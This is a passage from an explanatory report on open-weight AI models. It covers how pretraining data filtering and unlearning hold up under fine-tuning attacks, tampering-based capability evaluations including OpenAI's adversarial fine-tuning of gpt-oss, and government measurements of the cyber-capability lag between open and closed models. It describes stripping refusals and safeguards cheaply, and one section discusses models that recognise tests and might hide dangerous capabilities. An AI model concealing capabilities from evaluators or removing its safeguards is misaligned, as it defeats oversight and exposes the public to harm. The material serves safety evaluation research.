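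*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared filtering with an unlearning method called RMU. Before any attack, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, yet it needed fewer fine-tuning tokens than any of them to match an unprotected model. Poor performance before an attack is therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuning a safeguard will withstand.

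For these reasons, the *Deep Ignorance* blog post by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the work, argues that suppression after training is plausible only where users must go through an interface the developer monitors.

Missing information may not fully explain why filtered models relearn slowly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a retest of the published *Deep Ignorance* models, with a budget of a few hundred steps, in which researchers made the unfiltered model relearn more slowly than the filtered one without removing any data or changing its answers. Relearning speed therefore also depends on how a model's weights are arranged. The result applies to those runs and that budget, but it means a tester can't infer from slow relearning alone that a model lacks the knowledge.

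### How much fine-tuning a filtered model withstands

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in how their data was filtered. The researchers first used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats. In the stricter version, they removed every document containing at least two of the keywords, about 8% of the main training set. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

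O'Brien and colleagues tested hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP. They found that a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

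They then fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and could find no larger fine-tuning attack in comparable work. They reported substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times what the post-training methods achieved. However, circuit breaking did better than filtering on the ordinary multiple-choice questions before any fine-tuning, and combining the two methods gave the best protection across attacks.

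The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. This worked no better than filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspected that text resembling biology had helped the models guess well.

### What filtering leaves in place

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if it is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no tested combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

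This gap matters most for models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that a person can also find whatever a search tool can, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker when the documents are hard to understand or combine, because a capable model can help with that even if it never saw them in training.

Filters also miss things. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a study at Anthropic that filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance:

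(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Performance in general knowledge, coding and prose did not drop significantly. But the model kept two-thirds of its advantage, and the study did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the rest. One of the more elaborate filters slightly raised the hazardous score, although its main component had been the best at sorting artificial test documents. Developers therefore have to test the trained model as well as the filter.

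A model can also learn hazardous knowledge from the data left after filtering. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) nevertheless found information related to virulence in the internal activity of the version with 7 billion weights. That activity predicted virulence 77% better than the activity of a general language model did. There was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the test shows that the model has some information related to virulence but not how much the filtering kept out.

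Results also differ by type of harm. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does little for narrow topics or for tendencies such as producing toxic text. It is unclear whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive hacking, because the same knowledge serves both.

### Finer filters and suppression during pretraining

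Removing whole documents discards useful text along with the hazardous parts. Rathi and Radford tried removing individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as the subject to remove because the models they trained, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show enough dangerous ability to measure. They wanted the models to lose medical knowledge but keep their knowledge of biology.

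At the largest size, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token removal slightly reduced performance in biology and had no visible effect on more distant subjects.

The 7,000 figure describes how much the model failed to learn in pretraining, not how hard it is to teach later. In the fine-tuning test, the token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model to catch up with the unfiltered model, while the document-filtering model needed 1.5 times as many. Document filtering's advantage over post-training methods ranges from 1.5-fold here to more than tenfold in *Deep Ignorance*, which used larger models, a different subject and different tests.

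Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by training models against the unwanted subject during pretraining. The models had up to 1.03 billion weights, and the subject was again medicine. They removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens, and at regular intervals used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted the fine-tuning tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered model on PubMed, a collection of medical research papers.

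| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering and RMU | Filtering and suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

The advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold to twentyfold as the models got larger. The models lost little general ability, but they lost some knowledge of biology. Glarou and Jaggi stressed that every model caught up within the budget. Even the best-protected model needed only 0.01% as many tokens to catch up as its pretraining used.

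### What it costs to undo filtering

*Deep Ignorance* reported a fine-tuning budget of 10,000 steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimated that one such run would cost about $50, and that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. These estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable training data and knows how to fine-tune a model, which may be bigger obstacles than the price.

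Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere tested filtering training data for models that work with protein sequences instead of text. Scientists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and someone could misuse the models to help design a dangerous pathogen. The researchers trained models ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data.

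Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. As the unfiltered models grew from the smallest size to the largest, they got better at predicting the effects of mutations in proteins. The filtered models made only 36% of that gain on viral proteins, but 99% of it on other proteins. However, at the largest size, about three-quarters of the loss in predicting viral sequences came from one family of viruses, so the average is a poor measure of the effect on other families.

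Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. For a model with 3 billion weights, this took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering was moderately effective, but that an attacker with modest resources and the right data could undo it.

The token budgets in these studies differ enormously:

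| Study and model size | Safeguard | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion | Document filtering | 0.10 million; recovered | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion | Filtering and suppression | 2.09 million; recovered | 0.01% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion | Document filtering | 305 million; largest budget tested | 0.06% |
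| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | Removal of viral proteins | Up to 1.3 billion; recovered | Up to 0.4% |

Part of the difference comes from how the studies measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers after training on similar papers, which a model can get better at partly by picking up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. These two kinds of measure can diverge. In the Evo 2 study, within 100 steps of fine-tuning, the model became much better at predicting viral sequences but hardly better at predicting virulence. A figure such as "300 million tokens" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used, which is one reason to want a standard attack budget.

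It is also unclear how these results carry over to larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to recover what filtering had removed. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite, but they gave every model the same amount of training data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Neither trend is a safe basis for predicting the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, which has about 17 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models.

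Experiments on larger models would help, but Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that they are too expensive and slow for most academic and non-profit groups. The large AI companies have the money but disclose little about their pretraining. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biological material from the training data for its open-weight model. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which that filtering proved ineffective, but note that developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether filtering fails at that scale or this particular filter was too weak.

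## Tests of what a modified model can do before its weights are released

A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to know how well the model's safeguards resist tampering and what the model can do once someone has removed them. In worst-case capability testing, the developer modifies its own model as an attacker would and measures its dangerous capabilities before release.

### Why tests of the shipped model give only a lower bound

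Most safety tests send prompts to a finished model and score the answers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when the prompts use common tricks to get around refusals. The index helps a company choose a model for its product, but it is a poor guide to what the model could do if someone trained the refusals away.

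A model's refusals can completely hide what it is able to do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI could not finish a cybersecurity benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing, while Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Claude's users face its refusals too, because Anthropic hosts the model. If an open-weight model refused as often, its developer would learn nothing from the unfinished benchmark about what the model could do after other people modified it.

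Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, give two reasons why testing with prompts underestimates the worst case. Nobody can try every prompt, since there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. And people who hold the weights can change more than the prompt. In symbols:

best result from the prompts tried ≤ best result from any prompt ≤ best result from any prompt and any change to the weights that an attacker can afford

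A test of the shipped model measures what it can do unmodified, but an open-weight release also exposes the public to what modified versions can do. Tse and colleagues want developers to assess open-weight models against the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible.

A tester who also fine-tunes the model gets closer to that upper end. The result is still a lower bound, because a better attacker might get more capability out of the model. It is a fair estimate of the upper end only if the tester has at least as much skill, data and computing power as the people the test is meant to represent.

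Developers have often skipped tampering tests. Che and colleagues noted that Meta reported none before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that Alibaba reported none for Qwen-2.5 and that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations at all for R1.

### Tampering as an evaluation method

Che and colleagues wanted to measure how much prompt-based tests miss, so they needed models that hid a known amount of knowledge. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which answers 70% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and used eight unlearning methods to suppress that knowledge. They saved each model at several stages of training and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

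The table shows WMDP biology scores for the original model and for the best version from four of the methods. Random guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM (erasure of language memory) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
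| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the circuit-breaking model knew almost nothing about the subject. In fact it had kept most of the knowledge, and tampering recovered about nine-tenths of what the method had seemed to remove:

(66 − 26) ÷ (70 − 26) ≈ 91%

The best prompt attack recovered about 5%. TAR held up better, but that model struggled to write fluent text.

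Two of the six kinds of tampering fine-tuned the model on relevant material for at most 16 training steps. The better of the two did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder check, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran a prompt attack that they had kept secret from the colleagues who built the models. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues concluded that a short fine-tuning test gives a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve, which makes it useful for closed models as well. Tampering also took less computation than the leading prompt attacks.

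All of these results come from versions of one model with 8 billion weights. They concern knowledge that the original model had already shown, so they do not cover an attacker who tries to teach a model something new.

### How the gap changes with model size

Dombrowski and colleagues, at the non-profit FAR.AI, asked whether stripping safeguards matters more for larger models. They define the "safety gap" as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Measuring this directly would take a set of truly dangerous questions with expert answers, which would itself be dangerous to publish. They used a substitute:

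effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests the model answers × share of WMDP questions it gets right

The first factor measures only whether the model complies with open-ended requests about weapons and cyberattacks. The second comes from harmless questions on related subjects, so that refusals don't hide what the model knows.

The researchers applied the measure to Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the models without safeguards answered up to 95%.

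Taking 5% and 95% for both ends of the range, as an illustration, gives these values:

| Llama 3 model | With safeguards | Without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.05 × 0.55 ≈ 0.03 | 0.95 × 0.55 ≈ 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion weights | 0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 0.04 | 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.81 | 0.77 |

With safeguards in place, the two models look almost equally safe. Dombrowski and colleagues found that effective dangerous capability stayed roughly constant with size in the original models, so a developer that tested only shipped models would see no warning as its models grew. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate the gap before training, when they can still choose the model's size and how much to spend on safety.

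The trend is more reliable than the absolute numbers. A model that complies with 95% of requests and guesses every WMDP answer would still score 0.24. Multiplying the two factors assumes that a model is as good at dangerous questions as at harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may overstate the danger if that assumption is wrong. Fine-tuning worsened the models' answers to ordinary questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, although another method of removing refusals did not. The study covers two model families whose safeguards were not designed to resist tampering.

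### OpenAI's tests before it released gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before the release, the company fine-tuned a near-final version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

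The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. One round rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests and brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. Other rounds aimed to improve its skills in biology and cybersecurity. They left out a third area that OpenAI tracks, AI self-improvement, because they judged the model far from a dangerous level there.

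Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The main comparison was with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already placed below High. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals and tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run further tests.

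| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
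| SecureBio's tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking contests | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

On the test with long answers, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the approximate expert score of 20%. On ProtocolQA, it stayed below the expert score of 54%, even though the researchers had added training aimed at that weakness.

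Fine-tuning barely helped with hacking. The original model had never refused those tasks, so removing refusals made no difference, and most failures came from general faults such as poor use of time and tools. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional contest problems. They thought that many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code in private, but might deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

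Wallace and colleagues also examined whether filtering some of the biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data had lowered its performance in biology. They compared it with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose pretraining data OpenAI had not filtered in the same way. The two models performed about equally well in biology, so the filtering had achieved little. They suggested that attackers might also gain little by training gpt-oss on the kind of material that had been removed, but they did not test this.

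### How the results bore on the decision to release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions the company asked before release: whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to reach High capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that an adversary could not reach High capability this way. On the second question, the company found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to publish.

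The answer to the first question depends on two claims, that fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally no better than o3 and that o3 was below High. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, found the second claim hard to check. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for High in biology in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. o3 may have been only slightly below High. By METR's account, it had already beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. In July 2025, OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent product as High in biology.

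The evidence on the second question is stronger. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open models they compared it with, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. Even with that advantage, gpt-oss scored only slightly higher on most tests. But the finding applies only to the open models available in August 2025, and the tests mostly measured performance on harmless tasks that stand in for steps towards an attack.

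METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed each of the six most urgent. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It removed a comparison with an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but said its conclusions did not change.

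### How much testing a release warrants

Few developers could repeat this study, and many publish models too weak to justify it. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, do not account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches. Of the 37 open-weight model families they reviewed, released from 2025 to April 2026, only one satisfied all four, and most satisfied none. A model with missing evaluations is not necessarily dangerous, but outsiders lack evidence that it is safe.

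Proportionality also has a legal meaning. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a group from the European Commission's AI Office and outside institutions, apply a principle of EU law to the tests that regulators may demand. The principle has three parts:

- A test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
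- It is necessary if no equally informative test is less of a burden.
- It is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the information gained.

They recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to demanding ones only if the results are unclear or suggest danger. Their example is the risk that someone uses a model to find and exploit unknown software flaws. In the cheapest of three tests, the model receives strong hints about where the flaw is. A model that fails even with these hints is unlikely to succeed in the real world. If the model succeeds, the regulator can ask for a more realistic and expensive test.

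For an open-weight model, this reasoning works only if the tester first removes the model's refusals, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. The results of Che and colleagues suggest that removing refusals can take few resources, at least for a small model.

Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden of testing against the developer's size, capacity and plans for distributing the model. This helps small companies, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. Mougan and colleagues also give considerable weight to continuing tests until the evaluators are confident about the risk. A developer's small size is therefore a better reason to offer it help, or a cheaper test of equal value, than to excuse it from testing a highly capable model.

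Tse and colleagues propose scaling the amount of testing to the model's capability. A release that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, with an outside audit. One that matches them would follow standardised test procedures, and one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. Özcan and colleagues also propose tiers, in which how openly a model is released depends on its demonstrated safety and on the context.

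The simulated attacker's skill and resources are harder to scale down. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources close to the original developer's. Most people who download a model are ordinary users, but a professional team can strip its safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. A test based on what ordinary users can do would miss this risk. For the same reason, Tse and colleagues advise setting lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

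Shared tools can reduce the work of testing. Dombrowski and colleagues published their software so that others could measure the safety gap, and *TamperBench* offers a common set of attacks and measures. To limit repeat work, developers can follow Tse and colleagues' recommendation to retest the affected parts when the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release change materially. Casper and colleagues warn that the computation needed for each tampering test remains a serious obstacle to evaluating the thousands of models already on hosting platforms.

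### What testing before release can miss

**Stronger attackers.** Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's best training methods, but they listed several ways they might have underestimated the worst case. Their training sets were small and included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model only basic tools and did not restore the material OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data. METR added a case the study had excluded, in which a biology start-up could retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which others could then misuse. A small developer is more likely to underestimate the worst case because many later users may have more expertise and computing power than it does.

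A model's weights stay the same after release, but the software around them improves. Better software might partly correct the faults that held gpt-oss back in hacking, such as wasting time and giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which programs that tracked progress and split up tasks improved results. A developer can repeat the test after release, but cannot recall the model if such a program has made it dangerous.

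The comparisons also become outdated. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, so a comparison with o3 and the open models of mid-2025 cannot show what a release in late 2026 would add. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could gradually raise risk to a dangerous level even if no single release adds much.

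**Models that recognise tests.** A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied 15 models and found that their ability to distinguish tests from real use increases predictably with size. It warned that models might conceal dangerous capabilities during tests. Fine-tuning that rewards correct answers should make concealment harder, but only on tasks similar to those in the training.

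This awareness is also hard to measure. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), researchers asked models to judge whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from evaluations or real use. A fixed set of questions revealed the awareness well in some models and poorly in others, so the researchers chose questions separately for each model. A developer that finds no sign of this awareness may have asked the wrong questions.

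## Government measurements of the gap between open and closed models

The best closed models have so far reached each new level of hacking skill before any open-weight model. Government testers in Britain and the United States measure that lag in months. Once an open-weight model catches up, anyone can use the same capability without a provider's safeguards.

### The lag as a preparation window

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the lag as preparation time in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study from July 2026. Security teams with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can run something equally capable in private. One can write this as:

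preparation window = date the open weights appear − date defenders get an equally capable closed model

Anthropic used such a window in 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without human help. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits.

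Defenders can have less time to prepare than the measured lag. Most organisations could not use Mythos Preview to prepare because they had no access to it. Once a flaw is found, someone also has to write a fix and users have to install it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test at Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

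### UK AISI's study of July 2026

UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, each possibly the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release. The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or reverse-engineering a program. Eighteen of the tasks were suited to people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight required at least ten years of experience in the field. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

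At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which UK AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished with about the same result as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

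UK AISI concluded from these results that leading open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released from January to September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on the simulated network, where it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier when it was released.

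UK AISI gave the simulated networks less weight because it had only a few of them. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. The open models matched only closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen. UK AISI could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

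The open-weight models were much cheaper to run:

| Cost compared | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| The same | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| The same | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

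For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro (85 ÷ 1.19). Extra attempts can partly make up for lower skill, but they don't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

### How CAISI turns test scores into months

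The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, is part of NIST. It compares models with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability level θ and each task a difficulty level δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's capability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) by finding the values that best fit all the results together. A model solves half of the tasks whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI then puts the models on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task.

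CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were thus about 14 times better:

10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. GPT-5 was the closed model closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro in capability, so CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months, the time between the two models' releases.

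DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. On the benchmarks it chose to report, its model was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included some private ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%. Public problems can end up in a model's training data, and developers can choose which results to report, so lags calculated from developers' own figures are probably too short.

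CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2 overall, which puts it six months behind the leading closed models. In hacking, it was level with Opus 4.6, which puts it four months behind. UK AISI had also found a four-month gap on its short hacking tasks. The agreement is more convincing because the two institutes used different hacking tests.

GLM-5.3 followed in August, though Z.ai initially withheld its weights. Fasano and colleagues report that in September CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes a separate test by the security research firm Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

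### The tests of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July 2026, shortly before the Chinese company Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested the model. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a full exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the leading US models averaged 76%.

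Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading US models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

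These gaps are large, but they are hard to express in months because the 76% is an average for unnamed models. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, from two weeks earlier, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Opus 4.8 scored 38%. Kimi K3 was therefore not far behind models that any customer could buy, although it was well behind the best the governments had tested. Differences of a few points mean little here, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint one. Moonshot's hosting arrangements also limited which tests the institutes could run, and the institutes called the results preliminary.

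Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came much closer to the frontier. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports tests on three new cyber ranges with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June 2026 that UK AISI took to represent the closed frontier of that month. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) and *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) give further details.

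| Range | Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | The attacker starts inside a small corporate network with antivirus software on every machine | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | The attacker starts outside, with one vulnerable website to target | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
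| Zero Energy | The network has no planted attack path and no known weakness | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

With so few attempts, the two models could differ considerably. A 95% confidence interval for the success rate on Doing Life is about 7% to 65% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and about 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. The results rule out a huge gap but cannot show which model is better.

UK AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but did not have to modify Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the tasks. Moonshot had said that it cut hacking data before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Because UK AISI tested Kimi through an API, the result applies to downloaded copies only if Moonshot was serving the same weights.

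Each successful attack cost about $42, but an attacker also pays for failed attempts. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one and three in ten attempts succeed, the average cost per success on Doing Life is about $140 (42 ÷ 0.3).

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, closer to five months after Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July, while the capability available in open models had risen. Defenders can therefore face a harder problem with each open release even if the lag stays the same.

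By December, two newer closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed Zero Energy. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's most capable closed models in 2027. If that forecast is right, anyone could soon download a model able to break into a simulated network with no known weakness.

### Why the estimates range from two months to eight

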